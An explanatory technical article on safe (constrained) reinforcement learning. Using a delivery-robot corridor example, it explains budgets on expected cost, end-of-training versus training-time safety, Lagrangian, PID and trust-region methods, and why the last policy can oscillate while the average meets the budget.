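# Safe policy learning: training a policy that meets its safety constraints at the end of training rather than throughout it

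## What it means for the final policy to be safe

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. An agent trained only to maximise reward can cause harm. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns a high reward by driving fast but runs a higher risk of collision. Constrained reinforcement learning therefore adds a second number, the cost, which measures the harm the agent causes, and sets a limit on it.

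A designer can impose a safety limit on everything the agent tries while it learns, or only on the policy it ends up with. Safe policy learning takes the second, weaker requirement, so the agent may break the limit during training as long as the final policy keeps to it.

### A robot, two corridors and a budget

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two corridors on each trip across a building. The fast corridor earns a reward of 10 and leads to a collision with probability 0.10. The slow corridor earns 6 and leads to a collision with probability 0.01. The building's owner will accept an average of up to 0.04 collisions per trip.

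The robot's situation at a given step (standing at the fork with a parcel on board) is the state, s, and its choice of corridor is the action, a. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Take the fast corridor half the time" and "always take the slow one" are both policies. The cost, c, is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The owner's limit is the budget, d = 0.04.

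Together these make a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, who take the framework from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject, define it as an ordinary sequential decision problem with one or more cost functions added, each with its own limit. With a single cost, a policy has two scores:

J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

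J_C(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]

Here t is the step number, r is the reward and E is the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives later steps less weight. The problem is to maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

For a single trip each sum has only one term, and everything depends on p, the probability that the robot takes the fast corridor:

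expected cost = 0.10p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.09p

expected reward = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

Reward rises with p, the probability of taking the fast corridor, so the best policy makes p as large as the collision budget allows. Setting the collision rate, 0.01 + 0.09p, equal to the budget of 0.04 gives p = 1/3. The robot should therefore take the fast corridor on one trip in three, chosen at random, for an expected reward of 7.33. Always taking the fast corridor would earn 10 but cause 2.5 times the permitted collisions, while always taking the slow one would earn 6 and use only a quarter of the budget.

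The optimal policy for a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) may have to choose some actions at random. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) notes this and recalls the standard result that an MDP without constraints always has an optimal policy with no randomness. The reason for the difference is easier to see after a change of variables.

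### Cost as an average over what the policy visits

A policy does harm only through the states it reaches and the actions it takes there. Its state-action distribution, which many papers call the occupancy measure, records how often it visits each pair of state and action in a given environment. The symbol is d_π, where the subscript keeps it apart from the budget d. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, define the discounted version as

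d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s) π(a|s),

where P(s_t = s) is the probability of being in state s at step t. The weights γ^t add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor in front makes the whole distribution sum to one.

Their proof that expected cost is an average over this distribution takes a few lines. Because the cost is bounded and the sum converges, the average can move inside it:

J_C(π) = Σ_t γ^t E[ c(s_t, a_t) ]

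Next, write each average out over all the pairs the policy might be visiting at step t:

J_C(π) = Σ_t γ^t Σ_(s,a) P(s_t = s) π(a|s) c(s, a)

Swapping the two sums gathers, for each pair, all the discounted visits to it, and these amount to d_π(s, a)/(1 − γ). Hence

J_C(π) = ⟨c, d_π⟩ / (1 − γ),

where the angle brackets mean "multiply pair by pair and add up".

To check this with the corridor example, suppose the robot makes trip after trip with γ = 0.9, and let c(s, a) be the collision risk of each corridor. The best policy puts 1/3 of its distribution on the fast corridor and 2/3 on the slow one, so the averaged cost is 0.10/3 + 0.02/3 = 0.04, and J_C is 0.04/0.1 = 0.4. The discount weights add up to ten, so J_C equals the harm of ten trips, and the owner's budget of 0.04 per trip becomes a discounted budget of 0.4. Discounting also makes a collision twenty trips from now count for only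 0.12 of a collision today, which safety engineers may not want. For tasks of fixed length, *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) avoids this by using the undiscounted expected number of visits within one episode (one complete run of the task).

The formula also explains why the best policy under a budget may need to flip a coin. Milosevic and Scherf show that the distributions a policy can achieve are exactly those that satisfy a set of linear flow equations, which keep the visits to each state consistent with how often the agent starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Because the equations are linear, the achievable distributions form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, and the corners correspond to policies without randomness. Reward and cost are linear too, so without a budget some corner is always best. A budget cuts off part of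 the solid, and the best remaining point can lie on the cut, between two of the original corners. For the robot, the solid is a line from always-slow to always-fast, and the budget cuts it a third of the way along. Dividing each state-action pair's share by the total share of its state turns the chosen distribution back into a policy.

d_π depends on the environment as well as the policy. The same robot running the same policy in another building will visit different situations and have a different J_C, so a claim that a policy is safe always refers to a particular environment.

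### What the budget does not promise

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a limit on harm. The most important differences are between a cap on expected total cost, a cap on the probability of any failure during an episode, and a limit that the agent must respect at every step.

If the cost counts visits to unsafe states without discounting, a cap on the expected total is stricter than the same cap on the probability of failure. Every failed episode includes at least one unsafe visit, so the probability of failure can't exceed the expected number of unsafe visits. A robot that averages at most 0.04 collisions per trip therefore has a collision on at most 4% of trips. But a robot that hits the wall ten times on 1% of trips, and never on the rest, meets a 4% cap on failures while averaging 0.10 collisions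 per trip. Wachi and colleagues point out that some earlier work deliberately uses this inequality, capping the more cautious expected count in place of the probability, which is harder to work with.

The step-by-step limit is much harder to meet. Suppose the owner forbids any choice of corridor with a collision risk above 0.04. The one-in-three policy meets the original budget exactly, but it breaks this rule whenever the robot takes the fast corridor, where the risk is 0.10. Only the always-slow policy meets this limit, and it earns a reward of 6 instead of 7.33. If the owner bans collisions outright, the always-slow policy also fails, about once in a hundred trips.

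Some harms call for that stricter form. Zhao and colleagues, whose survey centers on such limits, describe a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface. One wrong release ends the task for good, however well the robot does on other trips. Much of the field still constrains the expected total cost, partly because existing algorithms can handle a cost that adds up the same way as the reward. This choice has also shaped how the field uses the word "safe". In *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Simão and colleagues explicitly define a policy as safe if its expected cost is below the threshold, so a robot that sometimes collides can still count as safe.

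### Safe throughout, or safe at the end

Training produces a sequence of policies, π_1, π_2, …, π_n. Safety throughout training requires J_C(π_i) ≤ d for every i from 1 to n, while safety at the end of training requires this only for π_n.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with no preference, discovers that the fast corridor pays better, overdoes it, and then corrects itself:

| Policy | Probability of fast corridor | Expected reward | Expected collisions per trip | Within budget of 0.04? |
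|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_1 | 0.50 | 8.00 | 0.055 | No |
| π_2 | 0.80 | 9.20 | 0.082 | No |
| π_3 | 0.60 | 8.40 | 0.064 | No |
| π_4 | 0.40 | 7.60 | 0.046 | No |
| π_5 | 0.33 | 7.33 | 0.040 | Yes |

This run meets the end-of-training safety criterion, but four of its five policies fail the training-time criterion. If the robot makes 100 trips with each policy, the owner should expect about 29 collisions. The budget allows 20, but the extra nine don't count under the end-of-training criterion.

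Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods with "safety after convergence", which may produce infeasible policies during training but arrive at a feasible one, from methods with "safety during training", which must keep every intermediate policy feasible. They define both for limits at every step, but the same distinction applies to a budget.

Other papers make the same distinction in different terms. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, contrast algorithms that yield a safe policy "after training" with those that are also safe during it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) separates methods that find a nearly feasible policy after enough attempts from learning without any violation. The stricter aim, safety during training as well, is usually called safe exploration. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in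 *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, formulate it as a budget that must be met in every episode. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it "anytime safe" and reports the percentage of policies encountered during training that were safe.

*Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (2021) uses "asymptotic" safety to describe methods that adjust a penalty on cost as they learn. Strictly, an asymptotic guarantee concerns the limit of endless training, but real training runs stop. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) set a more useful target in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*. After a finite number of episodes, the algorithm must, with high probability, return a policy whose reward is within a small ε of the best possible. The policy must also stay within budget under what they call strict feasibility, but may exceed it by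 up to ε under relaxed feasibility. With ε = 0.01, the robot's cost could reach 0.05, which would let it take the fast corridor on four trips in nine and earn a reward of 7.78. The guarantee holds only with high probability because the agent learns from random experience, and an unlucky run can mislead it.

Liu and colleagues also track violations during training by adding up how far each episode's policy is over or under budget. Undershoots cancel overshoots in this total, so it can make an algorithm look safer than it was. For example, if one always-fast trip overshoots the corridor budget by 0.06 and two always-slow trips undershoot it by 0.03 each, the sum is zero even though one policy in three was far over. They note that some earlier work adds up only the overshoots.

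In theory, training-time safety implies end-of-training safety, because π_n is one of the policies it covers. In practice, this depends on what the agent executed during training. Many methods wrap the learner in a shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions flagged as unsafe before the agent takes them. The method of Wendl and colleagues is similar. It adds the cost so far in an episode to a pessimistic forecast of the cost to come, and switches to a cautious backup policy if the total reaches the budget. Its guarantee covers the learner and the backup together, so the learner may not be safe if the backup is removed at deployment. Wagener and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, and give guarantees both for training with their intervention mechanism and for deployment without it.

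### Why settle for less

The main advantage of requiring safety only at the end of training is that the agent can explore more freely. Zhao and colleagues observe that methods that are safe only after convergence put no hard limits on what the agent may try, so they can learn efficiently, while methods that are safe throughout training search a smaller space and tend to be conservative. They also warn that converging to a safe policy can be difficult.

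Requiring safety only at the end of training also takes less prior knowledge. On its first morning, the robot doesn't know how dangerous either corridor is, so it can't tell whether any policy, even always-slow, is within budget. To be safe throughout training, it would have to be given that knowledge beforehand. Wendl and colleagues, for example, assume a backup policy that is already safe and known bounds on how sharply the environment's behaviour can change. An end-of-training method can instead learn which corridor is dangerous by having the robot use them.

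It is also hard to keep a policy fully safe throughout training. Achiam and colleagues designed their algorithm to respect the constraint at every update, but because it relies on approximations, they claim only that it nearly satisfies the constraint. They compared it on simulated robots with a primal-dual method, which alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the penalty on cost. The primal-dual method usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. Under the primal-dual method, it kept roughly to the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the penalty could adjust. Achiam and colleagues' algorithm stayed much closer to the limit throughout, though *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning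 using Unsupervised Action Planning* notes that its approximation errors still lead to violations in more complicated environments.

Requiring a policy to be safe only at the end of training is reasonable when accidents during training are tolerable. Liu and colleagues object that they often aren't, since even a brief lapse while training in a car or a factory may cause a crash, break equipment or injure a worker. Yang and colleagues therefore divide training between two agents. They train the first in a simulator or other controlled setting, where violations are acceptable, and then use it to keep the second safe while that one learns its task in the real world.

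## How an adjustable penalty brings a policy within its budget

A designer can discourage harm by subtracting cost from reward, so that a robot loses a fixed number of points for each collision. Choosing that number, the penalty weight, by hand is difficult. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, point out that the weight has no straightforward relation to the probability of staying safe, and that a heavy weight can produce policies that are safe only because they never reach the goal. Achiam and colleagues found that their four-legged robot ran up massive costs with a weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5. In primal-dual methods, the designer sets the budget instead, and the algorithm finds the weight during training.

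### The Lagrangian

The weight is the multiplier, λ, and it applies to the amount by which a policy exceeds its budget:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

This function is the Lagrangian. It enforces the budget if an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy is under budget, the opponent will choose λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the reward. The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward within the budget.

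Training uses the other order, improving the policy for a given λ and then adjusting λ. Paternain and colleagues prove that if the class of policies is rich enough, the difference between the answers from the two orders (the duality gap) can be made as small as one likes.

For the delivery robot, which takes the fast corridor with probability p, the Lagrangian is

L = 6 + 4p − λ(0.09p − 0.03) = 6 + 0.03λ + p(4 − 0.09λ).

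Training favours the fast corridor when 4 − 0.09λ is positive, because L then rises with p, and favours the slow corridor when it is negative. The sign changes at λ = 4/0.09 ≈ 44.4, the balancing multiplier. The fast corridor earns 4 more points and causes 0.09 more collisions, so the two corridors score equally when the penalty is 44.4 points per collision.

### One round of training

A typical round has four steps:

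1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their total cost, which gives an estimate of J_C.
2. Estimate the reward advantage of each action taken, A(s, a), which is how much more reward follows from that action than from the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Estimate the cost advantage, A_C(s, a), in the same way. Both usually rely on learned predictions, and errors in the cost critic, which predicts future cost, feed into the update.
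3. Make actions with a high A − λA_C more likely. For a neural network this means a small step along the gradient of J(π) − λJ_C(π).
4. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.

Suppose the robot currently takes each corridor half the time. Its average reward is 8 and the fast corridor gives a reward of 10, so the fast corridor has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.10 − 0.055 = 0.045. With λ = 20, the combined advantage is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, so the robot will take the fast corridor more often. With λ = 60, the combined advantage is 2 − 2.7 = −0.7, so the robot will take the fast corridor less often. In step 4, the policy's cost of 0.055 is 0.015 over budget, so a step size of η = 100 raises λ by 1.5.

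### Why early policies break the budget

If λ starts at zero, the first update trains on reward alone. Until λ reaches 44.4, every update moves the robot further towards the fast corridor. But the robot's measured cost has to exceed the budget for the penalty λ to rise.

Each round adds η times the excess cost to λ, so the excesses must add up to at least 44.4/η before λ can rise from zero to its balancing value. With η = 100, this minimum is 0.444. If the robot makes 100 trips with each policy, the expected number of collisions is at least 44 more than the budget allows.

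Raising η to 1,000 cuts this minimum to about four, but then a single bad round can push λ far past the balancing value. Theory also gives a reason to keep η small. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) note in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that proofs of convergence have relied on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, which implies that many policies may break the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

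A designer can also start λ higher. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a multiplier that starts below its optimal value makes violations during training inevitable. Achiam and colleagues tried a starting value of 1,000 on tasks where the agent is a simple moving point. The agent stayed within the limit, but its reward was substantially lower. They also argue that a high start gives no lasting protection, because the multiplier shrinks while the policy is under budget and is then too low if the agent later picks up a riskier behaviour, as the four-legged robot did when it learned to run.

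### Why a fixed multiplier fails

Fixing the multiplier at its balancing value does not guarantee a policy within budget. With λ fixed at 44.4, a trip through the fast corridor scores 10 − 4.44 = 5.56 and a trip through the slow one scores 6 − 0.44 = 5.56, so every mixture of the two scores the same. The one-in-three policy therefore ties with the always-fast policy, which is far over budget, and a solver could return either.

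No fixed λ makes taking the fast corridor on one trip in three the single best policy. At λ = 44, the fast corridor scores 5.60 and the slow one 5.56, so the robot should always take the fast one. At λ = 45, the fast corridor scores 5.50 and the slow one 5.55, so the robot should never take the fast one.

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a fixed multiplier is enough. Fixing λ combines reward and cost into one reward, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP, and an ordinary MDP never requires a random policy. The paper notes an exception for budgets close to the highest or lowest achievable cost. For example, if the owner allowed 0.10 collisions per trip, λ = 0 would correctly give the always-fast policy.

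An adjustable multiplier adds feedback. λ rises whenever p is above one third, which eventually pushes p back down, and λ falls whenever p is below one third. Feedback alone doesn't guarantee that p settles at one third, since p may keep oscillating around that value.

A fixed weight can work if it applies only to the excess over the budget. For the robot, such a score is

6 + 4p − σ max(0, 0.09p − 0.03),

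where σ is the weight. Up to p = 1/3 there is no penalty and the score rises with p. Past that point, raising p earns reward at a rate of 4 and loses 0.09σ, so any σ above 44.4 puts the highest score exactly at one third. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build their algorithm, FCPO, on this "exact penalty". They prove that it keeps the original optimum as long as σ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. This doesn't contradict the scalarization fallacy, because the penalty depends on the policy's total expected cost. No fixed number of points per collision can reproduce it.

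### Damping the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier as a controller, like a thermostat with the budget as its target temperature. They call the usual update integral control. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the running total of past excesses. That total peaks just as the cost comes back down to the budget, so the penalty is strongest when the policy no longer needs correcting, and the cost keeps falling below it. In one of their training runs, the cost and the multiplier oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart.

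Their method, PID-Lagrangian, adds two terms. Simplified, the multiplier becomes

λ = max(0, K_I × total past excess + K_P × current excess + K_D × latest change in cost),

where the three K's are strengths that the designer chooses, and the letters stand for integral, proportional and derivative.

The proportional term acts like friction. If the policy and the multiplier both change smoothly, and we ignore the limits on p and λ, then under the plain update p follows the equation of a weight on a spring:

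p″ = −0.09η(0.09p − 0.03)

Here p″ is the acceleration of p, and time is scaled so that p changes at a rate equal to the slope of L. The right-hand side always pulls p towards one third, but nothing slows p down when it gets there. Curvature in the reward and cost can damp the motion, but the robot's reward and cost are both linear in p. The proportional term adds −0.0081K_P p′ to the right-hand side, where p′ is the speed of p. This term always opposes the motion, so the swings die away.

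The same effect appears from round to round. When the robot in the five-policy training run cut its use of the fast corridor from 80% to 60%, its excess fell from 0.042 to 0.024. The proportional term would have shrunk immediately, while the running total kept growing.

The derivative term responds to the trend in cost. When the robot's cost jumped from 0.055 to 0.082 earlier in the run, this term would have added 0.027K_D to the penalty before the running total had built up much. Stooke and colleagues say the term acts predictively but may be prone to instability. One likely reason for the instability is that the change in cost is the difference between two noisy estimates.

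If the robot's rewards were twice as large, the balancing multiplier would double to 88.9, and settings tuned for the old rewards would no longer be suitable. The paper's second method avoids this problem by making the controller insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost.

Stooke and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Later tests were less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and a plain Lagrangian method, even after extensive tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, the average safety cost during training was 13.72 with PID-Lagrangian and 16.65 with the plain method, but in the worst 1% of cases it was at least 83 with PID-Lagrangian and at least 64 with the plain method. Sun and colleagues found that PID control met the limit quickly on simple tasks but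 swung back and forth across it on harder ones.

### Keeping every update within the budget

Trust-region methods try to prevent the overshoot instead of correcting it afterwards. A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the current one for estimates based on its data to remain reliable. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, chooses the next policy from this region by solving

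maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

The averages use states visited by the current policy, π_k, and actions chosen by the candidate, π. The distance D is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The first condition requires the candidate's predicted cost to stay within the budget. CPO also has a multiplier, but it computes a new one at every update instead of building one up over repeated violations.

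The prediction can be wrong because a new policy may reach different states. In the corridor example it is exact, since the robot comes back to the same fork whatever it chooses. In general, Achiam and colleagues prove that

J_C(π_(k+1)) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage in any state. With δ = 0.01, the policy could exceed the budget by up to 12.7ε when γ = 0.9 and by up to 1,400ε when γ = 0.99. For long tasks the bound therefore excludes very little. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that never breaks the budget in theory, but its steps are too small to be practical when γ is close to 1. CPO gives up that strict guarantee in exchange for larger steps.

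The working version is weaker still because it uses straight-line approximations of the reward and cost, estimated from a limited number of episodes. If a bad step leaves no policy in the trust region that fits the budget, CPO takes a recovery step that lowers cost without regard to reward. Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned prediction of whether the agent is about to enter an unsafe state. In their tests, this margin almost completely made up for the approximation errors.

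Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, attribute CPO's remaining overshoot to noisy cost estimates and to the constraint having no effect until the policy is close to the budget. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, makes the budget matter from the start by adding a term to the measure of distance that grows without limit as the new policy's unused budget shrinks to zero.

Suppose the robot takes the fast corridor on 10% of trips, which leaves 0.021 of its budget unused. With a logarithmic version of the term, the unweighted added distance is 0.19 for a move to 20%, 4.1 for a move to 30% and 65 for a move to 33%. A trust region of any finite size therefore keeps each update short of the budget, and the robot approaches one trip in three in ever smaller steps.

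If C-TRPO started from a safe policy and could solve this problem exactly, it would never exceed the budget. But the distance depends on the cost of a policy that the agent hasn't tried yet, so C-TRPO has to estimate it, and an error in the estimate can put the policy over budget. When that happens, C-TRPO switches to a recovery step that minimises cost. *CSPO* (2026) describes its updates near the limit as conservative but stable.

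RL-SGF, the algorithm in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also limits the size of each step so that the predicted rise in cost, plus an allowance for error in the linear prediction, stays within a fixed fraction of the unused budget. If the current policy is safe and the agent collects enough episodes, the next policy is safe with a probability that the designer can set to any value below one.

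### What the comparisons measured

Some experiments report the cost of the final policy, and others add up violations over the whole of training. Milosevic and colleagues use a total they call cost regret, which for a single cost is

Σ_k max(0, J_C(π_k) − d).

The robot's five-policy run had a cost regret of 0.087 and ended exactly on budget. A run that stayed exactly on budget for four policies and finished above it, at 0.05, would have a regret of only 0.01 but would fail the end-of-training criterion. Milosevic and colleagues report that C-TRPO had smaller violations than common alternatives while earning competitive rewards, but low regret alone doesn't establish that the final policy is safe.

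Early comparisons also gave conflicting results about which kind of method was better. CPO did better in the 2017 tests by Achiam and colleagues. In 2019, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a common set of tasks for researchers. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in that paper's comparison.

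*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* compared RL-SGF with CPO and a primal-dual method on a navigation task with five obstacles, using five training runs per method. One agent, a point that could move in any direction, started from a safe policy. The other, a wheeled robot that had to turn to change direction, started from a random policy that was usually unsafe. The table gives the average return (total reward, where less negative is better) over the last 100 training steps and the share of policies during training that were safe.

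| Method | Point: return | Point: safe policies | Wheeled robot: return | Wheeled robot: safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, λ starts at 0 | −52.99 | 26.68% | −60.54 | 2.17% |
| Primal-dual, λ starts at 4 | −55.53 | 85.37% | −60.66 | 83.28% |
| CPO | −41.33 | 99.88% | −61.52 | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | −39.95 | 99.96% | −48.01 | 99.83% |

Starting λ at 4 instead of 0 made a large difference to safety but little to return. With λ starting at 0, only about 87 of the wheeled robot's 4,000 policies were safe in an average run. The primal-dual method used a step size of 0.001 for both the policy and the multiplier, so slow adjustment may explain part of its poor results. The percentages also don't show how large the violations were or whether the last policy was safe.

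Sun and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps on eight simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a newer collection, and measured final costs against a limit of 25. FCPO combines its penalty on excess cost with a trust region, and still adjusts a multiplier as it solves each update. Each cell in the table gives reward, then cost.

| Task | CPO | PID-Lagrangian | FCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
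| PointCircle | 87.0 / 15.0 | 86.6 / 46.9 | 96.2 / 13.7 |
| CarCircle | 37.3 / 64.7 | 35.6 / 35.0 | 38.7 / 16.1 |
| PointGoal | 20.0 / 26.5 | 9.4 / 28.6 | 21.3 / 29.8 |
| CarGoal | 22.5 / 30.3 | 12.2 / 24.6 | 24.0 / 31.4 |
| Ant | 3,031 / 14.3 | 3,271 / 30.0 | 3,336 / 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,844 / 21.0 | 3,002 / 2.2 | 3,053 / 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 39.5 / 26.7 | 41.3 / 23.2 | 147.4 / 19.4 |
| Humanoid | 6,388 / 0.2 | 6,408 / 36.5 | 6,620 / 5.9 |

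FCPO met the limit on six tasks, CPO on four and PID-Lagrangian on three. FCPO also earned the most reward on every task, but it exceeded the limit on the two Goal tasks. CPO's result on CarCircle is doubtful because Sun and colleagues report identical reward, cost and spread for another method on that task.

These costs are averages, and individual trials sometimes varied widely. CPO averaged 15.0 on PointCircle with a standard deviation of 59.2, so some of its evaluation trials must have gone far over 25. The evaluation used one training seed and ten different test seeds, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if training were repeated.

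Sun and colleagues also switched off the policies' randomness for this evaluation, which they say is why FCPO earned 96 on PointCircle in the evaluation but only about 47 in training. When a constraint may require a random policy, switching off the randomness means the test measures a different policy from the one that was trained. The robot's fourth policy took the fast corridor on 40% of trips and was over budget, at 0.046 collisions per trip. Without randomness, it would always take the slow corridor, because that was its more likely choice, and would easily meet the budget at 0.01 collisions per trip.

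## Why the last policy can break a constraint that the average meets

The usual proofs for primal-dual methods concern the average iterate, a mixture of all the policies from training. Designers normally deploy the last iterate, the policy they have when training stops. The average can meet the budget exactly even when the last policy far exceeds it.

### A multiplier that never settles

Suppose that in every round the delivery robot switches completely to whichever corridor scores better under the current penalty (a best response). Below the balancing multiplier of 44.4 it always takes the fast corridor, and above it always the slow one. With a step size of 100, an always-fast round is 0.06 over budget and raises λ by 6, while an always-slow round is 0.03 under budget and lowers λ by 3. Starting from zero, λ climbs in steps of 6 to 42, jumps to 48, and then repeats the same three rounds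 forever:

| λ | Corridor | Reward | Collisions per trip | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Slow | 6 | 0.01 | −3 |
| 45 | Slow | 6 | 0.01 | −3 |
| 42 | Fast | 10 | 0.10 | +6 |
| Average | Fast one time in three | 7.33 | 0.04 | 0 |

The average over a cycle is the best policy the budget allows, but no single round produces it. If training stops in a round with λ at 42, the owner gets a robot that collides on one trip in ten. If it stops in either of the other two rounds, the robot is safe but earns only 6.

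Neither longer training nor a smaller step size helps. With a step size of 10, λ cycles through 45.0, 44.7 and 44.4, and only the last is below the balancing value, 44.44. λ swings a tenth as far as before, but the policy still repeats the same cycle of slow, slow, fast.

The average meets the budget because λ accumulates the excess cost, scaled by η. Over T rounds, the average excess is therefore at most (final λ − starting λ)/(ηT). Here λ never passes 48, so the average excess is at most 0.48/T, or 0.001 after 480 rounds, however much the individual policies vary.

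For CMDPs in general, Moskovitz and colleagues rely on a standard result from game theory, with the policy and the multiplier as the two players. If each player's average payoff approaches that of its best fixed choice in hindsight, as it does with gradient steps, the players' average choices converge to a saddle point, where neither can gain by changing alone. Their latest choices may never come close to that point.

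### Why the average is hard to deploy

One way to use the guarantee is to save every policy and deploy a mixture policy, which picks one of them at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and that the constraint holds only on average over the random choice. Any one of the saved policies may be far over the limit.

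How much this matters for the robot depends on how often it draws a policy. If it draws before every trip, it takes the fast corridor one time in three, as often as the best policy does. If the owner draws only once, at installation, the robot has a one-in-three chance of averaging 100 collisions per 1,000 trips instead of 10. A company that installed 300 robots this way could expect to meet the budget across its fleet, but about 100 buildings would have two and a half times the collisions their owners had accepted.

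The designer could instead test the saved policies and deploy one that passes, but in this cycle the only policy that passes is always-slow.

Averaging the weights of the saved neural networks would give a single network, but not the average policy. Suppose the robot takes the fast corridor with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w is a single weight. The two slow policies have w = −5 and the fast one has w = 5, so their average probability of taking the fast corridor is about one third. The average weight is −1.67, which gives a probability of only 0.16. Raising the fast policy's weight to 15 barely changes its behaviour, because it already took the fast corridor on 99.3% of trips. But the average weight becomes 1.67, which raises the probability to 0.84 and gives the robot 0.086 collisions per trip, more than twice the budget.

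Moskovitz and colleagues saw this failure in a two-state problem where the agent could take the rewarding action at most half the time. A standard method that stored the action probabilities in a table oscillated, but its average converged. When a neural network replaced the table, averaging the network's weights no longer worked.

In tasks with many states, even averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state can give the wrong cost, because the policies visit states at different rates. The correct procedure is to average the policies' state-action distributions and convert the result back into a policy. This is practical only when there are few enough states to list.

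### Swings that an averaged curve hides

Researchers usually repeat training with several random seeds and plot the mean, which can hide the oscillation. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot, the Walker, to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over seeds, but a single run swung between walking normally, which exceeded the limit, and lying on the ground, which met the limit but didn't move the robot forward.

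For example, if three training runs are each one round apart in the corridor cycle, their mean cost is 0.04 in every round. A plot of the mean is a flat line at the budget, even though in each round one of the three robots collides on a tenth of its trips.

The choice of test can also hide the problem. Moskovitz and colleagues found that an earlier paper had set the limits in one common benchmark at extreme values, where oscillation doesn't arise, so they put together five simulated control tasks on which standard agents do oscillate.

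### Optimistic gradients

Real training moves the policy gradually, but plain gradual updates still swing like a weight on a spring. The robot's Lagrangian can be rewritten around its balance point as

L = 7.33 − 0.09(p − 1/3)(λ − 44.4).

Moskovitz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which one player picks x to minimise xy and the other picks y to maximise it. Each player's gradient depends only on how far the other is from balance, so the pair circles the balance point at x = y = 0. A finite step follows the tangent to the circle and lands slightly outside it, so plain gradient steps spiral outwards at any step size.

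The ReLOAD algorithm replaces the current gradient, g_k, with the optimistic gradient 2g_k − g_(k−1). This adds the gradient's latest change to the current gradient, on the assumption that the next change will be similar. As the pair moves around the circle, the gradient turns, and adding its change bends the path inwards.

For the multiplier λ, the optimistic gradient is twice the current excess minus the previous excess. In the five-policy run, the robot's excess fell from 0.042 to 0.024 between the second policy and the third. With a step size of 100, a plain update would add 2.4 to λ. The optimistic update uses 2 × 0.024 − 0.042 = 0.006 and adds only 0.6, because the excess is already falling.

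It would be convenient to make only the multiplier optimistic and leave the policy's learning algorithm alone. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that this isn't enough in general. The xy game shows why. With a small step size h, the squared distance from the balance point changes each round by a factor of

- 1 + h² if both players use plain gradients,
- about 1 + h⁴ if one player is optimistic,
- about 1 − h² if both are.

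With h = 0.1, a pair that starts one unit from balance is about 12 units away after 500 rounds of plain steps. With one optimistic player it is still about one unit away, and with two it is within 0.08 units. One player's optimism almost exactly cancels the outward drift but doesn't move the pair closer to balance.

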